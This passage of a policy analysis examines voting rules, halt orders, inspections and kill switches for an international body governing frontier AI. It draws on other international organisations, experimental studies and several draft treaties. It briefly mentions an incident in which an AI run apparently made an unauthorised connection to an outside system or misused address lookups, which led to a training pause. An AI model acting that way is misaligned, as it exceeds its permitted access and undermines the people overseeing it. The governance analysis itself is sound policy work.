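| Hours to a few days | Keep the run paused, secure the computers, warn other governments | The agency's director | Temporary powers that expire unless the board renews them |
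| Days to weeks | Extend a pause or postpone a release | The board | A fixed date for the vote |
| Months | Set standards, delete a model, cut off a company's chips | The board, after a hearing | Rules for evidence and procedure |

OpenAI's pause shows how little time the middle rows of the table would allow. After the September incident, it suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models, then resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. The IAEA Board voted on Iran 12 days after its members received the report, at a meeting that was already scheduled. At that speed, an AI board would not have voted on extending the pause until after it had ended. To vote in time, it would need members on call and a way to vote remotely, whatever its threshold.

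If a temporary halt already contains the danger, a permanent penalty can wait for a proper hearing. Rushing the hearing through in a few days would make an abusive order easier to pass. OpenAI has said it will advocate compatible international approaches to the broader question of when and how AI development should slow or stop. Governments could spend months negotiating those rules, as they did after Chernobyl, and then apply them within minutes.

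Advance authorisation works only if the trigger is clear. A rule that names one technique, such as misuse of address lookups, would not cover others, while a rule against any "dangerous behaviour" would let the director stop almost anything. A trigger based on effects, such as an unauthorised connection to an outside system, would be easier to verify and harder to apply too broadly. It would still produce false alarms, which would do little harm if a pause lasted an hour but much more if the company had to wait for a divided board to lift it.

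The board would also have to adopt the trigger before members knew whose company would set it off. Russia and China accepted snapback in 2015 as part of a deal they wanted, but rejected its use against a partner in 2025. If the United States and China waited to agree on triggers until one of their companies was under suspicion, that company's government would have strong reason to refuse.

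## What do comparative data and laboratory experiments show?

The disputes over Iran and Syria may be a poor guide to how voting rules usually work, since they are well known partly because governments disagreed so strongly about them. Researchers have looked for more general patterns by comparing many organisations and by having students vote under different rules in a laboratory.

### How common is each rule?

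Blake and Payton (2015), in *Balancing design objectives*, recorded the voting rules of 266 organisations that governments founded between 1944 and 2005, about 80% of those that met their definition. For each organisation, they recorded only the founding rule for ordinary decisions by its highest body. Majority voting was the rule in 44% of the organisations, unanimity or consensus in 35%, and weighted voting in 18%. Nine organisations started without a rule.

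Organisations with more founding members are less likely to require unanimity or consensus. In Blake and Payton's statistical model, the chance that a typical organisation does so is about 50% with five founders, about 25% with 15, and close to zero with more than 40. A security task raises that chance by 48 percentage points. Being a bank or fund raises the chance of weighted voting by 76 points, because a bank needs the states that have the money. Having a major power among the founders raises it by 8 points.

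A worldwide AI agency would have features that favour all three rules. Its large membership would favour majority voting, its security role would favour a veto for every member, and American and Chinese participation would favour weighted votes. The IAEA had much the same features, and its founders chose majority voting, with Board seats reserved for the most advanced nuclear states.

Other things being equal, newer organisations in the data were more likely than older ones to choose unanimity or consensus over majority voting. The move away from unanimity that began with the nineteenth-century technical unions has therefore not been steady. Blake and Payton found no clear link between the voting rule and how democratic the founders were. In *Democracy, Autocracy, and the Design of International Organizations*, Tallberg and Vikberg (2025) found that the mix of democracies and autocracies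 was related to an organisation's design, but only in general-purpose organisations, and an agency that dealt only with AI would not be one.

Blake and Payton's figures cannot show how common supermajority rules are, because one category covers every equal-vote rule that gives no member a veto, from a simple majority to three-quarters or more. The figures also describe written rules rather than practice. Payton's related data in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* (2010) class the WTO as a majority-voting organisation, although it usually decides by consensus.

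### Why seek consensus when a vote is allowed?

Governments that expect to lose a vote often give way without one, as they do at the IAEA and in the EU Council. The chair of the IMF's Executive Board looks for the "sense of the meeting", which in practice means a position whose supporters hold enough votes to carry it. Blake and Payton note that sponsors at the Inter-American Development Bank, where members seldom vote, have withdrawn loan proposals that lacked the votes. But this explains only why the losers give in, not why the winners negotiate when they could call a vote.

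Payton argued that states press for consensus when they expect to be outvoted, whether they are weak or powerful. These are the poorer countries when votes are weighted by wealth, and usually the rich ones when each state has one vote.

The negotiations that produced the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention fit this argument well. Developing countries formed a group of up to 118 members, well over two-thirds of those taking part, and wanted to decide by simple majority. The United States, the Soviet Union, Japan and Western European countries wanted a stricter rule. They were outnumbered, but a treaty on mining the seabed would be worth little without the countries able to mine it, so the majority gave way. Under a "gentleman's agreement" of 1974, the conference would not vote on substance until it had exhausted every effort at consensus. It then needed a two-thirds vote to declare that consensus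 had failed before it could vote on the text. In April 1982 the United States asked for a vote on the finished treaty, lost by 130 to 4 with 17 abstentions, and has never joined.

Australia made a similar demand when it helped found the International Bauxite Association, a group of countries that mine the ore used to make aluminium. It was the only developed country among the founders and wanted decisions to be unanimous. The others agreed in order to keep it in. The oil exporters that blocked a voting rule at the climate talks in 1995 also expected to lose votes.

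Payton's statistical evidence is weaker than these cases. Only 18 organisations in the data had both a written consensus procedure and a formal voting rule. A major power had helped to found 78% of them, compared with 59% of organisations that had a voting rule but no written consensus procedure. With so few organisations, a gap of that size could easily be chance. Nine of the 18 weight their votes and nine give each state one vote. That split is compatible with pressure for consensus from either weak or powerful states, but the data do not record who asked for it. The count also leaves out consensus habits that members developed later, as in the UN General Assembly, which adopts about three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote although the UN Charter provides no consensus procedure.

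Richard Steinberg, an American scholar of trade law, studied who gains from consensus in a 2002 paper that traced how governments opened and closed rounds of trade negotiations under the GATT. He found that weaker states had real influence at the start of a round. Before the Uruguay Round of 1986–94, for example, a group of five developing countries and middle powers blocked consensus on the agenda. The United States, the European Community and Japan then added subjects that the five wanted. Payton points out that the rich countries would probably have lost a vote.

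At the end of the round, the two largest economies, the United States and the European Community, used their power outside the rules. They left the old GATT and joined the new WTO, which required every member to accept nearly all of the agreements as one package. A government that refused would have lost its guaranteed access to their markets. Most governments could not accept that loss, so they joined, although many disliked parts of the package. Steinberg concluded that consensus survived because powerful states could use it to learn what others would accept and to make the result look like an agreement among equals.

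His evidence covers one organisation and a few negotiations, and later events fit his argument less well. WTO members began another round in Doha in 2001 and never completed it, partly because India and other developing countries resisted what the United States and the EU wanted. Market power can make a consensus rule less of an obstacle, but it does not guarantee an agreement.

Consensus also makes private deals easier. Payton suggests that a government can drop its opposition, without going on record, in return for aid or a favour on another matter. Researchers can seldom confirm such deals because there is no vote to compare with what the government received. On an AI agency's board, a small country could let a halt order pass in exchange for a loan, leaving no record that it had doubted the evidence.

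### Do organisations that vote decide more?

If vetoes cause paralysis, organisations should adopt more decisions after their members give up the veto. Sommerer, Squatrito and colleagues (2021), in *Decision-making in international organizations*, tested this on 30 organisations from 1980 to 2011. They scored how far each organisation's members had replaced vetoes with majority voting, and compared the number of decisions it adopted each year with its own earlier numbers. Comparing each organisation with itself avoided judging the International Whaling Commission, which adopts about a dozen decisions a year, against the EU, which adopts hundreds.

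More majority voting was associated with higher output in the long run. Moving from the bottom quarter of voting scores to the top quarter was associated with a rise of 0.14 in the output index, where 1 means no change. The Lisbon Treaty raised the EU's voting score slightly in 2009, and the EU's output index rose by 0.04, or about 120 decisions, from 2010 to 2011. One year in one organisation proves little, but it gives a sense of the index's scale.

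The average effect is modest and rather fragile. It did not show up clearly in comparisons of output with only the previous three years. The long-run result also lost statistical significance without controls for lasting differences between organisations, or without controls for events that affected all of them in the same year. Where members had previously relied on consensus, a move towards majority voting was associated with lower output at first.

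Output, like Coleman's measure of a body's power to act, does not measure the quality of decisions. Judged by output, a board that went from two justified halt orders a year to a dozen abusive ones would seem to have improved.

Sommerer and colleagues found a more consistent result for outsiders such as scientists, companies and campaign groups. Giving them more access was associated with higher output where members could outvote one another, and with lower output where each member had a veto, probably because one government could then block whatever the outsiders helped to draft. Much of the knowledge about frontier models is in companies and universities, so an AI agency would depend heavily on outside experts, and it might get less from them under a consensus rule.

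People who work at international organisations also tend to think that consensus makes these organisations less effective. Panke, Polat and Hohlstein surveyed them for a study published in 2022. According to Forethought, organisations with consensus rules got lower ratings for solving problems, while regional organisations and those with independent secretariats got higher ones. These ratings are informed opinions, but an official who has watched one government block a plan for years may blame the voting rule for a dispute that would have continued under any rule.

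The voting rule may not be the most important part of an organisation's design. Lall argued in *Beyond Institutional Design* that organisations perform badly mainly because states use them to pursue narrow national interests, and that those with more freedom from governments do better. Sommerer and colleagues note that in Lall's results, freedom in practice helped but formal independence did not. In their own data, governments made fewer decisions where officials and courts had more formal authority, perhaps because governments spent more effort watching those officials and courts. An AI agency's charter could thus make its inspectors formally independent without making them more effective.

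### Strict rules and difficult subjects

These comparisons cannot easily establish cause, because governments do not choose voting rules at random. Hooghe and Marks (2014) argue that governments' willingness to give up a veto depends on the size of the membership and on how decisions might affect their standing at home. Governments have reason to keep the veto over decisions that could cost them an election or weaken their defences, but they would also find it hard to agree on such subjects under majority rule.

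The result can be misleading. Suppose that ten organisations deal with easy subjects, on which members adopt 80% of proposals, and ten deal with hard ones, on which they adopt 30%. If most founders choose consensus for the hard subjects but not for the easy ones, consensus will appear to reduce adoption even though the voting rule has no effect.

| | Consensus organisations | Majority organisations |
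|---|---|---|
| Easy subjects, 80% adopted | 2 | 8 |
| Hard subjects, 30% adopted | 8 | 2 |
| Average share adopted | 40% | 70% |

The gap in the averages probably reflects both the consensus rule and the subjects. Even if it came entirely from the subjects, a researcher who looked only at the averages would wrongly conclude that consensus blocks many proposals.

Comparing an organisation with its own past, as Sommerer and colleagues did, removes lasting differences of this kind. But governments often relax a rule when they already want to do more together, and the comparison does not correct for that. Members of the European Community, for example, already wanted a single market when they adopted majority voting for it in 1987, and that shared aim accounts for some of the later increase in lawmaking.

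The data also leave out organisations that were never founded. Australia might have stayed out of the bauxite association if the others had insisted on majority voting, and a worldwide AI agency might never start if the United States or China feared being outvoted. An organisation with a strict voting rule can look less effective than a similar one with a looser rule and still be better than no organisation.

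### Voting in the laboratory

Experimenters can avoid this problem by assigning the voting rule themselves. In 2013 the economists Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg reported an experiment in which groups of three divided a sum of money. One member proposed a split and all three voted on it. If the proposal failed, the sum shrank and the group tried again. First proposals failed more often under unanimity than under majority rule, as Buchanan and Tullock would have expected. Standard bargaining theory predicts agreement on the first try under either rule, because everyone knows that delay shrinks the sum.

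Two votes out of three are both a simple majority and a two-thirds majority, so this experiment cannot show how a supermajority short of unanimity would perform. In 2015 Miller and Vanberg published another comparison that included groups of seven. Proposals failed more often in the larger groups, and more often under unanimity. Many people rejected any offer below an equal share, and under unanimity one such person could stop a deal.

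That effect would grow quickly on a large board. Suppose each member other than the proposer independently accepts a proposal with probability 0.9. If unanimity is required, the proposal passes 81% of the time in a group of three and about 3% of the time on a board of 35. If the board of 35 requires only 24 votes, the proposal almost always passes. Real sponsors would do better than 3% because they revise a text until the objections stop, but revisions take time.

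Wrongful decisions are harder to study, because researchers have to know the right answer. In 2000 Serena Guarnaschelli, Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey solved this by asking groups to decide which of two jars they were facing. Each member privately drew one ball, whose colour indicated the correct jar 70% of the time. The researchers treated one jar as "guilty" and the other as "innocent", so that the group's choice resembled a jury verdict. They could then test Feddersen and Pesendorfer's prediction that under a unanimity rule, people will vote to convict against their own evidence.

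Under unanimity, members whose ball suggested innocence still voted guilty about 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six, compared with the model's predictions of 31% and 65%. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had warned that juries could convict the innocent more often under unanimity than under majority rule, but these juries did so less often.

The gap between 65% and 48% changes the result a good deal when six people must all agree. The table applies each rate to a jury of six, assuming that everyone whose ball suggests guilt votes guilty.

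| Members who vote guilty against their own evidence | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted |
|---|---|---|
| 65%, as the model predicts | 19% | 48% |
| 48%, as in the experiment | 7% | 64% |

If board members behaved like these students, unanimity would block more halt orders, both warranted and unwarranted, than the model suggests. The experiment therefore weakens the claim that unanimity fails to protect the accused and strengthens the claim that it leads to paralysis.

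Those figures come from groups that voted without discussion, which is unusual for a board. In 2011 Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv compared simple majority, two-thirds and unanimity rules, and let some groups talk freely before voting. The three rules gave clearly different results without discussion, but most of the difference disappeared when groups talked first. Those groups also decided better, because people generally told one another what they had seen. This happened even in some groups whose members had partly conflicting interests. An AI agency might therefore gain more from making its members share their evidence, if they did so honestly, than from moving the threshold between 18 and 24 votes.

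### From students to governments

That proviso is a major one because a student who reveals the colour of a ball reveals nothing else, whereas a government that shares what it knows may expose its intelligence sources, as can happen with challenge inspections. Students also play for small sums, usually anonymously, and rarely have to deal with each other again. Diplomats have instructions from their governments, remember past dealings, and can trade a vote on one matter for help with another. Such trades can secure the passage of a proposal that would have failed in the laboratory.

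In Miller and Vanberg's experiments, delay cost every group member money, so all of them had a reason to settle. But a government whose company faces a halt order gains from each week the board fails to agree, so the experiments probably understate how long it would hold out.

The direction of the laboratory results is therefore more useful than their size. It is reasonable to expect agreement to be harder when more members must consent, and to expect some members to vote against their own evidence if they think the others know better. But the 48% rate at which laboratory subjects did so is not a reliable estimate for ambassadors.

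In 2014 Brad LeVeck and colleagues published a study in which 102 senior people from government and business played the ultimatum game. The participants had an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. In the game, one person proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The experienced negotiators rejected low offers more often than students did, and the most experienced made the highest demands. If an AI agency's halt order needed every government's consent, its sponsors might have to offer terms that the last holdout considered fair, even if that government would still be better off with much worse terms than with no agreement.

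## What voting rules have been proposed for an international AI body?

Consensus is harder to reach when more governments have to agree, so one option is to require it from only a few. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty with an Executive Council that would initially consist of the United States and China and could act only if both agreed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects catastrophe if anyone uses present methods to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

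Most calls for an AI agency do not specify a voting rule. Chesterman and Hall wrote that the United States and China should not be allowed to hold the process "hostage" at the outset, but they did not say how many votes could overrule either country later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposed a network of national AI safety institutes with authority to pause development. Such a network would need a rule for cases where the American institute found a risk acceptable and the British one did not.

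In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that only one institution in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI, but they set aside the rules needed to enforce the ban on everyone else. *Taking control* (2023), by Miotti and Akash Wasil, would let MAGIC proceed "once world leaders and AI experts have determined" that doing so is safe. This wording could mean a unanimous summit or a narrow majority, and it does not specify who prevails if the leaders and experts disagree.

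### Who gets a vote?

Under the MIRI draft, other countries could join the treaty and attend Council debates by invitation, but they would have no vote unless the Council admitted them as members. Each Council member could also veto decisions of the Coalition Technical Body, the staff who would track AI chips and monitor training. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work without the two leading AI powers, and that the rules are easier to change quickly if few parties have to consent. The version they presented at a 2026 conference keeps this Council.

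The two powers could also amend the treaty by themselves, and the change would bind every other member. A government that objected could leave on a year's notice, but only after handing over or disabling its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. The right to leave, which usually protects weak states against a majority, would therefore protect them very little.

A closely related text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its Council has the same make-up as the UN Security Council, with five permanent members and ten elected ones, but no member has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority, and appointing or recalling the Director-General needs two-thirds. The treaty can be amended only if no member state votes against the change. This design would give smaller countries far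 more protection, but the United States and China would have to accept being outvoted on their most valuable technology.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers AI chips that enforce international rules automatically, so that a vote to change the rules would change what the chips can do. States could then combine to slow down the chips or models that another country relied on, perhaps to force it to share its technology. A major state would therefore want enough votes to block new rules alone, which means 12 votes on a board of 35 where changing a rule takes 24. The paper also gives the opposing argument, that a supermajority able to overrule a single state could prevent a dangerous concentration of power.

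Weighted voting is a possible compromise. *Stable AGI Governance through the International AI Governance Organization (IAIGO)* (Christoph, 2024) proposes an assembly in which countries with advanced AI would get 100 votes each, plus extra votes for their technological contributions. Other countries would start with 50 or 25, and companies and civil society groups would share 200. Critical decisions would need two-thirds of the weighted votes.

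The plan also caps the voting power of any member or coalition at 40%. If a coalition means any group that votes the same way, nothing could pass. If it means only a formal alliance, the cap would prevent one bloc from passing critical decisions but not from blocking them, because blocking takes just over a third of the votes.

### What 52% of the votes can do

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes an organisation that would build AGI itself, called "Intelsat for AGI" after the satellite organisation. It would have nine founders: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be for countries that obey the organisation's limits on training, and the remaining 23%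 would be for sale to other governments and to companies.

Votes are allocated by equity, and the United States holds at least 52%. Most decisions need a simple majority, so it could pass or block them alone. Major decisions, which include deploying a model, releasing its weights and setting the principles it must follow, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The United States could block any of these alone, and so could any four of the other founders together.

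If all the equity carried votes, passing a major decision would take a fairly broad coalition. The United States and five other founders of average size would have about 61% of the votes and would need about 5% more from other holders. The United States and all eight other founders would have 67%, just enough to pass a major decision on their own.

But companies can buy equity without getting votes, which raises everyone else's share of the votes. The 10% reserved for compliant countries may not carry votes either, since Forethought lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership. The table shows the effect on the American share.

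| Equity without votes | US share of votes | Further share needed for two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 57.8% | 8.9% |
| 23% | 67.5% | None |
| 33% | 77.6% | None |

The United States would have a two-thirds majority by itself if at least 22% of the equity carried no votes. This could happen if companies bought nearly all the equity on sale. It could also happen on the first day, because the organisation would sell that equity in stages and no one could vote the unsold part.

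The founders' test would then be the only check on the United States. Forethought includes that test in its main proposal, but the draft treaty in the appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. Under that text, the United States might be able to deploy a model or amend the treaty without the support of any ally. The omission is probably a mistake in what Forethought describes as work in progress, and adding the test to the draft treaty would fix it.

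Requiring two-thirds of all equity, including equity without votes, would be a worse fix. If only the nine founders had votes, they would together hold 67% of the equity, so any major decision would fail without the vote of even one founder with an average share. A similar choice, between counting votes cast and counting all members, decided Bustani's dismissal at the OPCW.

Forethought gives the United States a majority mainly because it expects Washington to refuse anything less. It adds that without this arrangement the United States would probably dominate AI anyway, and that one country can decide ordinary matters quickly. It concedes that the founding group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. China may join but is not a founder, so it would depend on four American allies to vote against an abusive American proposal.

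### Halting a training run

The MIRI draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, so no vote is needed to halt them. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors can refuse. If monitoring later reveals worrying behaviour, the technical body can order a pause until it considers the run safe.

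The veto greatly weakens this pause. Each Council member can veto the technical body's decisions, and the draft makes no exception for pause orders. The United States could therefore apparently cancel a pause on an American run, and China could do the same for a Chinese one. A monitored run would need both governments' approval to start, but only one government's support to continue after inspectors found a problem.

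The draft's emergency procedure is also ambiguous. If waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it. Scher and colleagues comment that the technical body's quick decisions are subject to a veto by any Council member. If a member can use that veto on the first day, either government could cancel an emergency change immediately. A charter could prevent this with one sentence suspending the veto for the 30 days.

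The If Anyone Builds It draft gives its Director-General the same 30 days, but no single government can cancel the change. The Council has 24 hours to seek consensus on keeping it, and then decides by a majority of the members present and voting. With 5 votes in favour, 4 against and 6 abstentions, the new limit would stay. The agency's staff can also order a pause, which no government can veto.

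Intelsat for AGI does not list halting one of the project's own runs among the major decisions, so the United States could order or refuse a halt. To protect the other founders, the data centres would have kill switches, and the leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to them. If one leader can use a switch alone, New Zealand could stop a run that governments with 98% of the votes wanted to continue. However, half of the computing power would be on American soil, and an American government that had decided to seize the project would presumably try to disable the switches first.

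Christoph proposes two inconsistent emergency procedures. In one, the chair of IAIGO's Executive Council and two deputies can order an immediate shutdown, and the full Council must review it within 48 hours. In the other, two-thirds of the "available" Council members can act, and the review may take seven days. If only six members were available during a crisis, four could decide for everyone. The Council would also include leaders from private companies, so someone ordering a shutdown might work for a competitor of the affected company.

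Christoph is equally unclear about the Council's normal voting rule. He says the Council uses qualified majorities instead of vetoes to prevent gridlock, but he gives no percentage. Later he contrasts the emergency vote with "the usual consensus requirement".

### Inspecting a great power

Article X of the MIRI draft requires "approval by consensus of the Executive Council" for a challenge inspection. As long as the Council has only two members, either one can therefore block an inspection of itself. The draft cites the Chemical Weapons Convention as its model, but under that treaty an inspection goes ahead unless the executive council votes to stop it, so the accused state has no such veto. In MIRI's *Summary*, a later and shorter version, the Council still acts by unanimous consensus and approves these inspections.

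Scher and colleagues rely on other ways of catching violations. Inspectors would have continuing access to the declared data centres, both powers would use their own intelligence services, and the technical body would have to give them everything it learned. The draft would also grant whistleblowers asylum. These measures would probably make cheating at a known site difficult. But challenge inspections are mainly useful at undeclared sites, where the suspected government could refuse them.

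Excluding the accused from the vote would solve the problem by leaving the accuser as the only voter. Either power could then inspect the other on demand. That may be acceptable, since the draft already limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each country, which would keep a rival from using them for constant harassment. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet medium-range missiles gave each side a yearly quota of short-notice inspections, though only at listed sites. The draft would also need to change its rule that lets the inspected country help choose the inspectors, because a government could keep rejecting names to delay an inspection it couldn't veto.

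If the Council grew to five members, for example, and acted by consensus, excluding the accused country would not be enough, because one of its allies could still block an inspection.

A blocked inspection could lead to an attack. Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence may sabotage or bomb the facilities as a last resort, without first asking the Council. The Council reviews the attack afterwards, but the attacker could veto a finding against itself. Each great power could therefore veto an inspection but not an air strike. Scher and colleagues included the article to make deterrence clear, and they argue that no treaty can stop a state from defending itself. The threat might persuade a suspected government to let inspectors in, but it might also lead to an attack on an innocent site that nobody had been able to check.

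The If Anyone Builds It draft requires 8 of the Council's 15 votes for an inspection. The accused country can vote, but to block the inspection it would need seven other members to vote no, abstain or stay away. Even the five permanent members together could not stop an inspection that eight of the ten elected members wanted. Of all the proposals, this one has the strongest rule for inspecting a great power, so it is probably also the hardest to get a great power to sign.

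Christoph would require no vote for routine inspections. Inspectors would visit high-risk sites every quarter and others every year, and 30% of inspections would be unannounced. A great power therefore could not block a visit by finding allies on the Council. If it shut the inspectors out, however, IAIGO would ask the UN Security Council to help enforce its rules, and any permanent member could veto that help.

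Under Intelsat for AGI, "enforcement" is a major decision. If that covers disputed inspections, the United States could always block an inspection of its own facilities. Forethought hopes to restrain the United States mainly by using kill switches and by splitting the encrypted weights among the nine founders, so that using the weights requires six of them.

### Relaxing a safety limit

Scher and colleagues present consensus as a safeguard against weakening the rules. They write that their agreement is "resilient to short-term pressures to relax thresholds", because both powers would have to agree. This works well if only one government wants to race ahead, but it fails if both do, for example because each has a company close to a profitable breakthrough. Other countries would then share the risk without having a vote.

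The draft also lets the technical body authorise exceptions to the limit, including runs above 10²⁴ operations, for activities such as medical technology that the Director-General considers safe. An exception stands unless the United States or China vetoes it. Granting an exception is therefore easier than relaxing the general limit, which requires both governments to agree.

Consensus also makes it hard to tighten a limit, and an unchanged limit could become looser in effect as methods improve. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, after three years a training run at the 10²⁴ limit could produce a model as capable as one that would have needed 27 times as much computing at the start. The draft bans much of the research behind this trend, but its authors do not expect the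 ban to stop all progress. The Director-General could lower the limit for 30 days, after which either power could let the old limit return.

The If Anyone Builds It draft requires two-thirds of the Council, or 10 of 15 votes, to grant an exception, but only a simple majority to raise the limit for everyone. Eight members who lacked the votes to exempt one medical project could instead raise the limit for every project in the world, provided the Director-General proposed the change. Raising the limit should require at least as many votes as granting an exception.

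Forethought's proposal has a similar gap. The project's safety policy needs two-thirds of the votes, but the proposed organisation also sets a computing limit for runs outside the project, initially 10²⁷ operations. Changing that limit is not on the list of major decisions, so the United States could change it alone. In IAIGO, revising the safety tests requires approval from both a scientific board and an ethics commission, so at least one captured committee could not revise them by itself.

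| Proposal | Halt a training run | Inspect a great power | Relax a safety limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Staff can order a pause, but either power can apparently veto it | Both powers must agree | Both must agree, but exceptions stand unless one vetoes |
| If Anyone Builds It draft | Staff can order a pause | 8 of 15 votes | Simple majority, or 10 of 15 for exceptions |
| Intelsat for AGI | United States alone, or a founder with a kill switch | United States can block one of itself | Two-thirds of votes for safety policy, United States alone for the outside limit |
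| IAIGO | Chair and two deputies, or two-thirds of available members | No vote for routine visits | Scientific board and ethics commission for safety tests |

### Should stopping and permitting need different majorities?

Suppose that allowing a dangerous run does three times as much harm as delaying a safe one. By Maggi and Morelli's formula, a vote to permit a run should then need 27 of 35 members, and a vote to stop one only 9, because the possible gains and losses are reversed.

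These two thresholds are equivalent because, if permission takes 27 votes, any 9 members can prevent a run by withholding theirs. A low threshold for stopping a run and a high one for permitting it both put the burden on whoever wants to proceed.

Problems can arise when the threshold for stopping a run differs from the threshold for restarting it. If 9 members can stop a run and 18 can restart it, a board divided 20 to 15 in favour of the run could get stuck in a cycle in which the minority stops it and the majority restarts it. If 18 members can stop a run but 27 must agree to restart it, a halt that passed on a pretext could stay in force long after half of its supporters had changed their minds, as happened with names on the UN sanctions lists. A halt that expires automatically avoids the second problem because nobody has to find votes to end it. A ban on renewing a halt without new evidence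 would limit the first problem.

Researchers disagree about who should bear the burden of proof, which matters as much as the number of votes required. In the review by Scholefield and colleagues, Righetti wants tests that would clearly persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether it helps non-experts make a biological weapon. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety. Current tests cannot certify that a model is safe, so the evidence will often be inconclusive. In those cases, a board whose members all voted honestly would let a training run continue under Righetti's approach but stop it under Miotti and Wasil's.

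The If Anyone Builds It draft allows a training run below the ban's threshold to start if the agency does not answer its application within 30 days. The agency can extend the deadline when it notices a difficult case, but an overworked office that missed one would approve it by accident. The MIRI draft requires written approval, which is safer on this point but also lets one power stall the other's harmless research by never signing.

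The best objection to making halts easy to order is that governments could abuse them. At a threshold of 9 votes, the hostile bloc of 15 governments in the earlier model would win every vote for a halt without persuading anyone else. Even a thirty-day halt may be long for a company in a close race, and a series of short halts on different grounds could do as much damage as a permanent one.

One remedy is to make the accusing governments accept the same halt. The MIRI draft lets its technical body pause a whole "class of training runs" as well as a single run. If 9 governments could pause training only by pausing every run above a given size, they would have to stop their own companies too, and a halt meant only to slow a rival would become much less attractive. Governments without leading AI companies would still have little to lose, so the bloc would need to include some governments that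 have them. An order against one named company could keep the ordinary threshold, since some dangers come from a single model.

Kill switches would make stopping easiest. Scher and colleagues mention an option outside their draft for discouraging withdrawal from the treaty. The United States and China could install switches that let either country permanently shut off the other's chip clusters. But one government acting alone could then cause a loss that no later vote could reverse. A switch that cut the power for a few days would be much easier to justify, because the other government could show in the meantime that the alarm was false.
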